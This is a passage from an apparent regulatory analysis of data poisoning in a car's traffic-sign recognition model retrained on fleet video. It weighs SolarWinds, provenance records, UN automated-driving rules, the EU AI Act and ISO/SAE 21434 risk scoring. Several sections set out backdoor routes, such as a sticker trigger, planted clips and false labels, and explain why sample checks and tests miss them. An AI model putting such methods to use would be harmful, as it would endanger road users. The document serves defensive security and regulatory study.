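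SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key, so checking the signature would not have revealed the backdoor. The company released the affected updates from March 2020, and up to about 18,000 customers installed them. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation before it contacted the attackers' server. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered it while investigating a break-in at FireEye.

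The SolarWinds attack was close to the situation in row 12.3, since someone had manipulated the software before it went through an intact update process. A poisoned traffic-sign recognition model is similar because the right company signs compromised software in good faith. But several of the methods that helped after SolarWinds would not work on the model.

Once FireEye knew which file to examine, analysts could identify the added code and publish descriptions that let other organisations search for it. A poisoned model contains no added code. Its file has the same format and number of weights as a clean one, and the response to the sticker may be spread over many weights that also help to recognise ordinary signs. Existing methods for finding backdoors in models look for suspicious behaviour or statistical traces rather than added code.

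The Orion backdoor also had to contact a server outside the victim's network, which left traces that defenders could look for. The backdoor in the sign reader needs no connection, because the attacker activates it with a sticker.

Comparing builds would not help either. After the attack, SolarWinds began to build its software in several separate environments and compare the results, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way. The SolarWinds source code was clean, and the compromised build differed from it. In the altered-scene attack, the engineers train on exactly the clips they intended to use, so if the manufacturer trained the sign reader three times on the same poisoned clips, all three models could learn the same backdoor. The models would also be difficult to compare, because training on graphics processors often produces slightly different weights each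 time.

### Extending the chain of custody to the data

The main reply to this view is that a manufacturer can hash and sign a clip, a label or a list of 20,000 clips as easily as an update package. It could then document every step from the camera to the released model, and refuse to release a model if the record of any step is missing. Several schemes for doing this already exist, mostly from outside the car industry.

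A dataset hash is the simplest way to link a signature to the training data. The manufacturer hashes each clip together with its label, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash remains. With 20,000 clips this takes 15 rounds. If anyone later changes a label, the final hash changes. At 10 megabytes per clip, a month's data come to 200 gigabytes, which a single processor can hash in well under an hour.

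A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), specifies what the statement should contain and how well the build system must protect it. At SLSA's level 3, the people who define the build steps must not have access to the signing key, which makes a false statement much harder to produce. For the sign reader, an attestation could list the hashes of the dataset and the resulting weights, the version of the training program and the settings.

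OpenSSF also published the first stable version of a tool for signing machine-learning models in April 2025. The tool hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes. When a supplier trains the model, the manufacturer can use the signature to check that it received the right one. If only the weights are signed, the signature, like an update signature, doesn't show what data the model was trained on.

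An AI bill of materials is a list of the components of an AI system, including its datasets. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, have covered AI since 2023 and 2024 respectively. Such a list can include hashes, but much of it consists of declarations by the supplier, for example about how the data was collected. A buyer can check the hashes but has to take the declarations largely on trust.

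For the altered upload, the important record is the car's signature on each clip. The car would sign with its own private key, held in secure hardware, and the back end would reject any clip without a valid signature from a known car.

| Record | Altered back end | Altered upload | Altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature by the car on each clip | Exposes changed clips, and added ones that no car signed | Stops senders without a car's key | No effect |
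| Dataset hash | Exposes changes made after hashing | No effect | No effect |
| Build attestation | Exposes training on other data or with another program | No effect | No effect |
| Model signature | Exposes a change to the weights after signing | No effect | No effect |
| AI bill of materials | Helps if someone checks the hashes in it | No effect | No effect |

These records work best against tampering with the back end. If an employee changes stored labels from 50 to 80, the dataset hash changes too, and the training program can be set not to start when the hashes differ. The employee would also have to change the recorded hash, so the manufacturer should keep it where the people who handle the clips cannot write to it. Someone who swaps the dataset just before training, as the SolarWinds attackers swapped a source file, would have to get past the attestation.

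However, if a dishonest worker at the labelling firm enters 80 in the first place, the hash preserves the false label. The records can show which account entered it, so the manufacturer can recheck that account's other labels, but they do not prevent the attack. A better defence here, unrelated to signatures, would be to have two people independently label a sample of the clips.

The records only partly protect against altered uploads. Signing clips stops an attacker without a car's key from imitating a car from a laptop. It also links every clip to a car, which makes it possible to enforce a limit on the number of clips per car. But an attacker who owns a car can place a screen in front of its camera, or feed images into the cable between the camera and the computer, and the car will sign a scene that never existed. Signing inside the camera would prevent the cable attack but not the screen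 attack, and an attacker who extracts the key can sign any clip.

In the altered-scene attack, all the records are true. A genuine camera in a customer's car filmed a real sign on a public road, nobody changed the clip afterwards, and the manufacturer trained on exactly the data it recorded. The labels are also correct if the attacker put the stickers only on genuine 80 signs. A check of the chain therefore finds no missing or false links.

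Provenance records would still be of some use once somebody noticed the stickers. If the records include each clip's position, the manufacturer can find all the clips of those signs and list the models it trained on them. To do this, it has to keep the link between clip and model for as long as those models are in use. European data protection law may require it to delete the video sooner, because clips from public roads often show people and number plates. In that case it should at least keep each clip's hash, position and label, as far as the law allows.

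## The view that this belongs to automated-driving approval and AI guidance

Even a complete record of where every clip came from does not show whether the retrained model reads signs correctly. A third view holds that this is the question that matters, and that it belongs to AI safety assurance. On this view, the people who approve the driving function should answer it, while the rules on cybersecurity and updates cover protecting the servers and delivering the file.

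The argument is based on what happens on the road. If a tired labeller in the running example marks forty snow-covered 50 signs as 80, the next model may misread snowy signs, although nobody attacked anything. The driver faces the same danger as if someone had planted the clips, and the engineers would respond to both faults in much the same way, with better labels and wider tests. Whether a bad clip was an accident or an attack hardly matters if the manufacturer can show that its model drives safely, and a clean audit of its servers gives little reassurance if it can't.

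No government or association seems to have made this argument in full for manipulated fleet data. Its parts come from the UN's new rules on automated driving and from the AI work of the World Forum (WP.29).

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task while they are active. UN Regulation 185 (R185) falls under the 1958 Agreement and is the basis for type approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and small four-wheeled vehicles (categories M, N, L6 and L7). Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a separate 1998 agreement, which the United States and China have also joined, and it binds manufacturers only through national law. According to a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, *Proposal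 for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should start the national adoption process, and a party that decides against this gives WP.29 its reasons in writing.

Under these rules, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of audited processes for handling safety risks throughout the life of the ADS. It must also submit a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on their safety. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data for later oversight, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

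Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted the rules, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports attached to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach has an advantage for learned models, because no fixed list of tests can cover every street, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, supported the adoption of GTR 26 but criticised its general standard, that an ADS perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It said the draft did not explain how to measure that level and that its testing obligations had "no defined threshold for completion". An assessor of a retrained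 model would have the same difficulty.

R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice on 30 July 2026, giving the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. In June, UN News had expected this to take about a month. China has already published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721, for vehicles that drive themselves with or without a person ready to take over (levels 3 and 4). It applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

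### Training data, cyber threats and updates in the new rules

NHTSA described the draft of GTR 26 under six headings: general requirements for the vehicle, interactions with the user, the safety management system, testing, the safety case, and monitoring after release. None is specifically about training data. The subject could still come up, because a management system for the whole life of an ADS would ordinarily include retraining, and an assessor could ask for evidence about the clips as part of the safety case. But if the assessor doesn't ask, the manufacturer has no heading that would remind it to cover training data.

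UNECE's *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025) lists a proposal for guidance on assessing AI datasets for automated driving among the documents for GRVA's September 2025 meeting. The draft guidance and interpretation document for the ADS rules does not appear to treat dataset assessment as a separate topic. The GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summary of the May 2026 draft covers driving performance, simulation, the safety case and reporting, and describes the document as explaining the requirements "without introducing new obligations". GRVA was due to consider a revised version in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

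The ADS rules contain provisions on cybersecurity and software updates, but the UN group responsible for R155 and R156 has yet to finish reviewing them. The review was on its agenda in June and September 2026, and the summary of the September minutes on GlobalAutoRegs gives no result. In October 2025 the United Kingdom submitted draft provisions on both subjects in UK's *ADS* (2025), and a related proposal would have deleted a paragraph on validating software updates. "System updates and thresholds" was still on the drafting group's list of future work in May 2026. The negotiators therefore still consider it an open question how large a change to a model must be before the authority looks at the safety case again.

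A passage proposed for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report, after release, "any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (electronic control unit). An earlier wording required that the unit be compromised. The new wording is broader and would arguably cover a poisoned perception model running on such a unit, but only if the manufacturer identifies the threat. The passage would also require reporting to align with R155 in countries that apply that regulation, so even here the drafters rely on the cybersecurity rules for handling attacks.

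The drafting group has asked for a mandate to amend both sets of rules, with final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). In October 2026 the European Commission proposed, among other changes, an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and an explicit way for monitoring results to trigger a review of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs). Japan asked for a separate discussion of systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because their inner workings are hard to inspect and their errors hard to reproduce (GlobalAutoRegs). Neither paper is specifically about poisoning, but both concerns would apply to a backdoor.

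All this concerns vehicles that drive themselves. In the running example the driver remains responsible and the sign reader only advises the cruise control, so the car needs no R185 approval and the manufacturer needs no safety case under it. Most of the cars that upload clips today are also driver-assisted. A manufacturer might use one perception model in both its assisted and its automated cars, and the evidence for the automated cars would then also be relevant to the assisted ones. But if it retrains the models separately, R185 provides no assurance about the car in the example.

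### From the "Considerations" to a working group

For driver assistance, this view has to rely on the approval rules for each function and on guidance for the people who apply them. The first UN document on AI in vehicles was UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It began as a draft resolution at GRVA, which had worked on the subject since December 2020. In November 2023 the carmakers in OICA wanted it to be a formal resolution to make it more visible. By January 2024 GRVA had renamed it a guidance document, and in March Canada and the European Commission argued that WP.29 did not even need to endorse it, but WP.29 adopted it in June.

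The document recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it also recommends that updates not significantly modify certified functions without a return to certification. How this applies to the sign reader depends on the word "significantly". The manufacturer compares the new model with the old one on ordinary signs, finds a slight improvement, and reasonably concludes, from what it knows, that the certified function has not changed much. But the backdoor changes the function a great deal, only for signs with the sticker. The recommendation would restrain a manufacturer that wanted to add a major new ability by update, but it does little about a change that the manufacturer doesn't know it has made.

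Five months later the United Kingdom raised a problem for assessors. Several UN regulations, including those on braking, steering, emergency braking and driver control assistance, already require a functional safety assessment, but WP.29 had no framework for assessing AI as part of it. The debate is recorded with *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), a paper from the UK Department for Transport (DfT). The Netherlands pointed to R155 and R156 as useful precedents for audits. The United States thought a full regulatory framework was premature while the technology was still developing, and OICA wanted a new group to interpret existing general AI laws for the car industry without adding requirements of its own.

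In March 2025 the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a working group on AI. Manufacturers were presenting vehicles with AI features in safety-critical functions, and authorities and their technical services lacked "a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", according to UNECE's *AI* (2025). WP.29 agreed to set up the group, and the European Union added that the group's work should not stop countries from drafting binding rules later. In March 2026 Sweden supported a revision of the group's terms of reference but said that, in the longer term, someone must clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI, which a reference document alone would not do.

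This complaint about a missing frame of reference is the best evidence for the third view, because it comes from two governments whose authorities grant approvals. Italy's audit guidelines for R155 also support the view, because they require no knowledge of machine learning.

### Data poisoning in the AI group's drafts

The drafts do mention data poisoning. In April 2026 the group circulated a catalogue of 23 risks, arranged by stage of an AI system's life, that explains how each could compromise safety. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) mentions poisoning among the examples. For each risk, the catalogue lists relevant parts of other documents, such as ISO/PAS 8800 (a safety standard for AI in road vehicles) and the EU AI Act. A fuller draft in May puts poisoning under data management, together with distribution shift, in which road conditions have changed from those in the training data.

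This placement suits the third view because it treats attacks and unintended mismatches as two ways training data can fail. Manipulating the input to a finished model is a separate item under operation. France argued in June for keeping that item, which suggests somebody had wanted it removed. The stickered sign belongs in both places, because it first poisons the training data and later manipulates the input to the finished model. A manufacturer that gave the two items to different teams could easily miss the connection.

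It is uncertain how much of this will survive. OICA and CLEPA submitted a shorter list of 14 risks (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)) and later asked for deletions and mergers. The American carmakers' association AAPC wanted neutral factual statements that would not pre-empt regulation. Germany and Japan instead proposed recommended requirements, including some for datasets and for checks throughout the vehicle's life. The United States marked parts of the draft as outside the group's mandate. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, in the version sent to WP.29 in June, still has a data management stage, but poisoning no longer appears by name in the summary on GlobalAutoRegs.

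The June draft takes some of its risk management practices from R155 and R156, as well as from ISO standards on functional safety and AI risk. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, an undated text on AI in automotive safety systems rules out learning in the field for regulated safety systems. It treats every retrained model as a new version that needs validation, verification and assessment before release under R156. Both texts therefore assume that R155 and R156 continue to apply, and neither supports replacing them with AI guidance for poisoned data.

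WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year in June 2026, and a formal document is due in June 2027, according to the July session report (UNECE, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The document's structure may change again before then. A proposal from the same month, with the same title (UNECE, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), would move the risk-by-risk table of practices to an annex and organize the main text by theme. A single risk such as poisoning is easier to find in the table. The reference document will not be binding, whatever its final form, and the group has been advised to avoid "prescriptive guidance" when drafting it (GlobalAutoRegs).

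### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about attacks on training data. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to "data poisoning", the Act's term for attacks that manipulate the training data. If Article 15 applied to the sign reader, an authority could ask for the manufacturer's measures against poisoning without first interpreting a row of Annex 5.

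It does not apply directly, however. Article 2 of the Act exempts AI from most of the Act's requirements when it is in a product covered by the older EU laws listed in Section B of Annex I. Those laws include the EU's framework for vehicle type approval and its General Safety Regulation for vehicles. The Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts delegated acts on AI safety components under the type-approval framework and implementing acts on automated vehicles under the General Safety Regulation. A carmaker therefore has no duty under Article 15 itself, but later vehicle rules may impose a similar one.

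This is the position under the Act as adopted in 2024. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to simplify it. Article 15 would bind carmakers directly only if the amendments had removed the vehicle laws from that list, which would have gone against the aim of simplifying the Act.

The Act's structure also counts against part of the third view. Article 10 deals with ordinary data quality and requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers poisoning. The EU therefore covers the mislabelled snowy signs and the planted stickers in the same chapter of an AI law, but under different duties, and treats the stickers as a security problem.

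### Whether a safety case can answer an attacker

Suppose the sign reader is part of an automated car, so R185 applies. In the safety case, the manufacturer would claim that the car reads speed-limit signs reliably in the conditions it is designed for, and would probably support this by claiming that the training clips represent those conditions and are labelled correctly. Much of the evidence for such claims is statistical and relies on the assumption that errors occur independently of how anyone checks for them, but an attacker can choose errors that pass the checks.

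Twenty of the month's 20,000 clips show a 50 sign with a sticker and are labelled 80. If the manufacturer rechecks a random sample of 500 clips, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the twenty. If one does turn up, it looks like any other mistake, because an ordinary labelling error rate of 1% produces around 200 wrong labels in the month's data. If the attacker put stickers only on genuine 80 signs, the labels would be correct and rechecking them would not reveal the attack.

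Test drives and held-out clips have a similar limit. If the model reads 30,000 test signs without an error, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that it misreads fewer than one in 10,000, provided that the signs on the road resemble those in the test. But an attacker decides how often stickered signs appear, and may put stickers on none before approval and on every sign along one road afterwards. More testing on ordinary signs gives a tighter bound on the error rate for those signs, but doesn't show the authority how often stickered signs will appear.

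The proposals for the draft guidance mostly take the same statistical approach. In April 2026, the European Commission suggested that manufacturers could evaluate how well their scenarios cover the driving task by looking at the operational environment, driving skills, scenario types, compliance with the rules of the road, and how these interact, but a backdoor trigger such as a yellow sticker on a sign changes none of these. Assessors who choose their own confirmatory tests may draw on the scenarios in the safety case, so their tests are also likely to miss any trigger the manufacturer didn't think of. SAE International, the engineering association, proposed that a performance issue found after release should count as an unreasonable risk only on the basis of an analysis of its frequency and severity, but a backdoor that nobody has used yet has a frequency of zero.

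A safety case doesn't have to assume that nobody has tampered with the data, though. The manufacturer could claim that the model reads signs correctly even if an attacker controls up to 20 clips a month, and produce evidence for it. One published technique, deep partition aggregation, would suit such a claim. The engineers split the data into, say, 50 parts by a fixed rule, train one model on each part and let the models vote. Each planted clip can influence only one model, so if all 50 would otherwise read a sign correctly, twenty planted clips can change at most twenty votes and the majority is still correct. However, each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data and usually performs worse on ordinary signs. The guarantee also no longer holds if the attacker controls more clips than assumed, and with stickers on 50 busy signs, customers' cars might supply hundreds.

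The number 20 cannot come from driving tests. Somebody has to estimate how many clips an attacker could place, by which route and at what cost, and R155 already requires this threat analysis. The June draft's sources include ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, but that standard excludes cybersecurity threats. A safety case built on it alone would therefore not cover the poisoned clips. The cybersecurity file could also leave them out if its writers assumed that the quality of training data was the safety team's responsibility. Each file might then refer to the other, and each assessor might accept the reference.

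Under the present wording of R185, an assessor could close this gap by asking which assumptions about fleet data the safety case depends on, and then reading the part of the cybersecurity risk assessment that supports them. The assessor would need access to the R155 file, which may depend on cooperation between authorities if one country grants the cybersecurity approval and another the ADS approval.

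## Whether retraining on field data counts as development or operation

The cybersecurity risk assessment can support a safety case only if it covers the fleet data, and whether it has to depends partly on whether retraining counts as development or operation. Customers' cars record the clips in everyday use, engineers train the model at the back end, and any harm occurs on the road, perhaps months later. If retraining counts as development, the manufacturer has to examine the risks of each new model before releasing it, whereas if it counts as operation, the manufacturer mainly monitors for problems and responds to them. R155 and ISO/SAE 21434 both cover the vehicle's whole life, but they divide it into phases differently.

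### Phases of a vehicle type and kinds of work

R155 defines its phases by the status of the vehicle type. Under paragraphs 2.5 to 2.7 of the text published by UNECE, the development phase is the period before the type is approved. The production phase lasts as long as the manufacturer builds the type, and the post-production phase lasts from then until no vehicle of that type is in operation. Retraining a model after approval therefore falls in the production or post-production phase, however much development work it involves. Read literally, though, the definitions leave the weeks between approval and the start of production outside any phase.

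R155 applies its phases to vehicle types, so one perception model can be in all three phases at once. Suppose the manufacturer in the running example has stopped building its estate car, still builds its hatchback and is waiting for approval of a new van, and all three use the same sign reader. The June model is then in post-production for the estate, production for the hatchback and development for the van.

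The CSMS has to cover all three phases, so the manufacturer cannot ignore poisoning in any of them. The main difference is in the testing. Paragraph 7.3.6 requires sufficient tests of the security measures before type approval. The van's tests could include the June model. The hatchback's tests ended years ago with an earlier model, and the regulation does not require them to be repeated for each update, though the manufacturer must confirm to the authority at least once a year that its mitigations still work. If the manufacturer notifies the authority of a new model, the authority can accept it under the existing approval or carry out a further assessment and ask for another test report. But the manufacturer first decides whether to notify the authority, and one that regards quarterly retraining as routine probably will not.

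ISO/SAE 21434 instead groups activities by kind of work. The official preview of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), lists Clauses 9 to 11 as covering the concept, product development and validation at vehicle level. Three post-development clauses then cover manufacturing and assembly (12), incident response and updates (13), and the end of support and decommissioning (14). Since updates come under operations and maintenance, a reader could conclude that retraining is maintenance. Packt's handbook chapter *Operations and maintenance* describes the phase similarly, with cyber defence shifting to incident response once the product is on the road.

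However, under requirement RQ-13-03, also in Clause 13, engineers must follow the standard when they develop updates and the related functions "within the vehicle". This wording comes from *ISO/SAE 21434标准要求梳理及翻译* (Walker_Lee, 2025), a blog post with an unofficial transcription of the standard's requirements in English and Chinese. Its clause structure matches the preview. Engineers who make an update must therefore return to the development clauses, even though the update itself is listed under operations.

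The development clauses apply to the software components of vehicle systems, including a retrained model, even if the words "within the vehicle" limit the requirement to the software that receives and installs updates in the car. That reading might leave out training at the back end, but it is open to argument because the retrained model is itself an update that ends up in the vehicle. Older designs are covered too. SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) covers systems whose development or modification began after the standard's publication in August 2021, and a model retrained this year is a modification even if engineers designed the car in 2018.

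The two texts are therefore compatible. Retraining the hatchback's sign reader is development work under ISO/SAE 21434 and happens in the production phase under R155. Neither text supports treating the retraining as operation only, although collecting the clips is clearly part of operation.

### What the development clauses ask of a retrained model

The standard requires a reuse analysis when engineers plan to modify an existing component, to use it in another environment, or to reuse it unchanged although relevant information about it has changed. Retraining is a planned modification, so it requires this analysis. In the analysis, the engineers identify what has changed in the component and its operational environment, and examine the effects on security, including whether earlier assumptions still hold. They then list the documents that are missing or out of date and plan the remaining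 work.

With a release every three months, the example manufacturer would do this four times a year. For the June model, the engineers would record about 60,000 new clips. Suppose the manufacturer had also changed its labelling contractor in April. The analysis would include this change only if the engineers regarded labelling as part of the sign reader's operational environment, and many would take that phrase to mean the road and the rest of the car.

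Before release, the manufacturer also needs a cybersecurity case, which is a convincing written argument, backed by evidence, that the component is secure. The manufacturer decides whether to have the case independently assessed and gives reasons based on risk, and someone independent reviews those reasons.

The standard allows the manufacturer to adapt these activities if it can justify the changes. A sensible arrangement would be to analyze the retraining process thoroughly once, then briefly check each quarter whether it has changed. This works only if the first analysis covered where the clips come from.

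The development clauses were also written with conventional software in mind. Clause 10 has requirements on programming languages, coding guidelines, weaknesses in the architecture and test coverage, but none on training data. A team could meet most of them with a poisoned model, as long as the code around it was sound. The most relevant provision is a recommendation to test for unidentified weaknesses, and a team that doesn't do so has to explain why.

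### Monitoring, incidents and the end of support

Clause 8 covers continual activities, which run alongside all the others until the manufacturer ends cybersecurity support. The manufacturer selects sources of information, such as vehicle logs, suppliers, customers and security researchers, and sets criteria for sorting the information. Information relevant to a vehicle system is a "cybersecurity event". The manufacturer examines the event for weaknesses and analyses whether an attacker could exploit each one, which would make it a vulnerability. It then assesses and treats the risk, or removes the vulnerability with an available fix. If the treatment calls for incident response, Clause 13 requires a plan with remedial actions, the people responsible for them, a communication plan and criteria for closing the case.

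Suppose a driver reports that the car read a 50 speed limit sign with a yellow sticker on it as 80. If the manufacturer sorts reports only by whether they show evidence of hacking, it will treat this one as an ordinary complaint, and nobody will open the risk assessment.

Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, found a further problem with the standard's definition of an incident as a "situation in the field that can involve vulnerability exploitation". If "in the field" means during operation, the definition excludes incidents during development. In the example, the IT department might discover in May, a month before the June model's release, that somebody had changed labels in the training store. On this reading, there is no incident because no car has the model yet, so Clause 13 requires no response plan. The IT department would presumably deal with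 the break-in under its own rules, but it might not tell the people responsible for the sign reader. Grimm and colleagues propose a definition that includes violations of the organisation's own security policy, so that breaches during development count.

The obligations in the two texts also end at different points. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a manufacturer may end cybersecurity support for a product if it has a procedure for telling customers. Under R155, the post-production phase continues until the last vehicle of the type is out of use. *End of Cybersecurity*, a German position paper in the Bundestag's lobby register, concludes that manufacturers and their suppliers have to run the CSMS indefinitely. It also quotes the UN interpretation document, which allows the CSMS to include procedures for the end of support, possibly including disconnecting non-mandatory functions. In the sign-reader example,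 the manufacturer could disconnect the sign reader from cruise control in old cars when it stops retraining, so that a backdoor in the last model would have much less effect.

If the manufacturer leaves the link in place, it needs records for as long as the cars are on the road. ISO/SAE 21434 requires it to keep the configuration information needed for a product's security until support ends, and this should include a list of the clips behind each model. R155 requires it to keep the material it made available for inspection at approval until ten years after production ends, but this need not include anything about later models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 what happens to a manufacturer's post-sale duties when it ceases operations. Germany pointed out that annual reports under UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, are required only until production ends.

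### Who assesses the risk, and when

The classification matters most inside the company, because it decides which team looks at a new model and what prompts it to do so.

| | Retraining as development | Retraining as operation only |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The team responsible for the sign reader | The team that monitors vehicles and handles incidents |
| What reopens the assessment | Every planned change to the model | New information, a suspected vulnerability or an attack |
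| When | Before release | Usually after release |
| If nobody notices anything unusual | The analysis takes place anyway | The assessment stays as it was |

The last row matters most for poisoning, because a successful backdoor gives nobody a reason to investigate. R155 makes the manufacturer responsible under either classification and requires it to keep the risk assessment current, but doesn't list the events that call for an update. Grimm and colleagues, who drew on project work and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies, found that ISO/SAE 21434 is not much clearer. It applies the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in the concept phase and mentions updates to threat scenarios only in a side note about evaluating events. Grimm and colleagues propose managing TARAs continually and updating them in several cases, including during the development of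 a software update. A manufacturer that adopted this would reopen the TARA for every retrained model. The existing reuse analysis partly serves this purpose, but it is easier to do superficially.

If a supplier trains the sign reader, it knows which clips went into the training set, while the manufacturer knows what the cruise control does with a reading of 80. A supplier that doesn't know about the cruise control might reasonably rate a misread sign as a nuisance. Clause 7 of the standard requires the two companies to agree in writing who carries out which activities and what information they share. The Vehicle Certification Agency points manufacturers to this clause for managing supplier risk under R155. Grimm and colleagues found that companies often struggle with this because TARA results are sensitive and there is no common format for exchanging them.

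### Whether the pipeline belongs to the item

A TARA analyses an "item", which in ISO/SAE 21434 is the set of components that carries out a function of the vehicle. The engineers draw the item's boundary, but the standard covers electrical and electronic systems in the vehicle and their interfaces. According to NewTec, a German engineering company, the standard does not apply to external systems such as servers for remote diagnostics. A server that stores training clips is presumably external too.

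The boundary divides the retraining pipeline in an awkward place. The following classification is an interpretation of the two texts.

| Part of the pipeline | ISO/SAE 21434 | R155 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, selection rule and upload software in the car | Inside the item | Part of the vehicle type |
| Upload channel | The car's end is inside, the server's end outside | Interaction with an external system |
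| Data store | Outside, but possibly part of the operational environment | External system |
| Labelling tool | Outside, but within the duty to manage tools | Supplier or service dependency, if a contractor runs it |

The labelling tool is more likely to get attention than the data store. Under requirement RQ-05-14, the organisation must manage tools that can influence the cybersecurity of an item or component. The labelling tool can do this because it decides whether a sign counts as 50 or 80, and so can the training program. The clips are harder to classify because they are neither tools nor "work products", the standard's term for the results of cybersecurity activities.

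This difference in scope is easy to miss because R155 and the standard are so similar. The Vehicle Certification Agency says that the requirements of R155 map closely to those of the standard, and Grimm and colleagues cite the interpretation document for the view that following the standard is a good way to achieve at least partial compliance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the World Forum considered updating that document in June 2022 to reflect the final version of the standard. A manufacturer that submits its item TARAs as its R155 risk assessment may therefore believe the assessment is complete, although paragraph 7.3.3 also covers interactions with external systems.

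### One TARA, two scopes

In a TARA, engineers first identify assets, which are objects of value such as data or software, and the damage that could follow if an asset lost a property such as integrity or confidentiality. They describe how this could happen (the threat scenario) and rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy harm to road users, each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. Then they work out the attack paths, the actions an attacker would have to take, and rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. The harm and feasibility ratings together give a risk value from 1 (minimal) to 5. Finally, the engineers decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

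For the sign reader, the result depends heavily on the scope. The ratings below are illustrative, and no manufacturer or authority has published them.

| Step | Only the vehicle in scope | Retraining pipeline added |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The perception model in the car | The same model, plus the clips and labels at the back end |
| Damage scenario | The car reads a 50 sign as 80, the cruise control accelerates, and the car hits a pedestrian | The same, possible in every car with the update |
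| Threat scenario | Someone replaces the model with a manipulated one | Someone plants clips from which the next model learns a backdoor |
| Attack path | Defeat the signature check and install the manipulated model | Put stickers on genuine 80 signs, wait for the next release, then put one on a 50 sign |
| Impact | Severe | Severe |
| Attack feasibility | Very low | Medium |
| Risk value | 2 | 4 |

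The impact rating stays the same because a collision with a pedestrian at 80 km/h is likely to be fatal, and the scale has no higher rating for a fault that the whole fleet shares. The attacker no longer has to defeat any protection in the car, which changes the feasibility of the attack.

The feasibility ratings use the attack-potential approach, one of three that the standard recommends. It scores an attack on the time it takes, the expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, and the window of opportunity. More points mean a harder attack, and on the example scale in an annex, up to 13 points is high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For a severe impact, an example matrix in the annexes assigns these four levels risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively. The matrix gives the following illustrative results for the vehicle-only attack and the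 three routes through the pipeline.

| Factor | Manipulated update file | Altered back end | Altered upload | Altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 27 | 22 | 14 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium |
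| Risk value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

These totals assume that the planted clips would teach the model the backdoor, which would need to be tested by experiment. They also depend heavily on a few judgements. If an assessor decides that anyone can reach a road sign at any time, the window of opportunity for the altered scene falls from 1 point to 0, which lowers the total to 13 and raises the risk value to 5. If the assessor instead counts the months of waiting for the next release as part of the attack, the time score rises from 4 points to 17 and the risk value drops to 2, although the attacker does nothing while waiting. A dishonest labeller who already has an account has a much easier window of opportunity than an outsider, scoring 1 point instead of 10, so the altered back end also reaches medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

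The impact rating is also debatable. The standard derives safety ratings from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, and an assessor might choose "major" because the driver can brake. On the example matrix, the vehicle-only analysis would then give a risk value of 1. For threats with that value, the standard allows the manufacturer to skip the cybersecurity concept, the product development requirements and validation. With the pipeline in scope, the altered scene would still have a risk value of 3.

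Published scores vary just as much. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) scores 42 threats to automated vehicles with DREAD, which averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. "Machine learning tampering" received 2.4, the lowest score, and "Decision AI model poisoning" received 3.8, tied for the highest. Both have the same ratings for damage and exploitability, so the gap comes from the other three. For affected users, for example, tampering was rated 2 and poisoning 4. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't use DREAD, so these scores can't be compared directly with the values above, but they suggest that a score depends heavily on how the assessor describes the threat.

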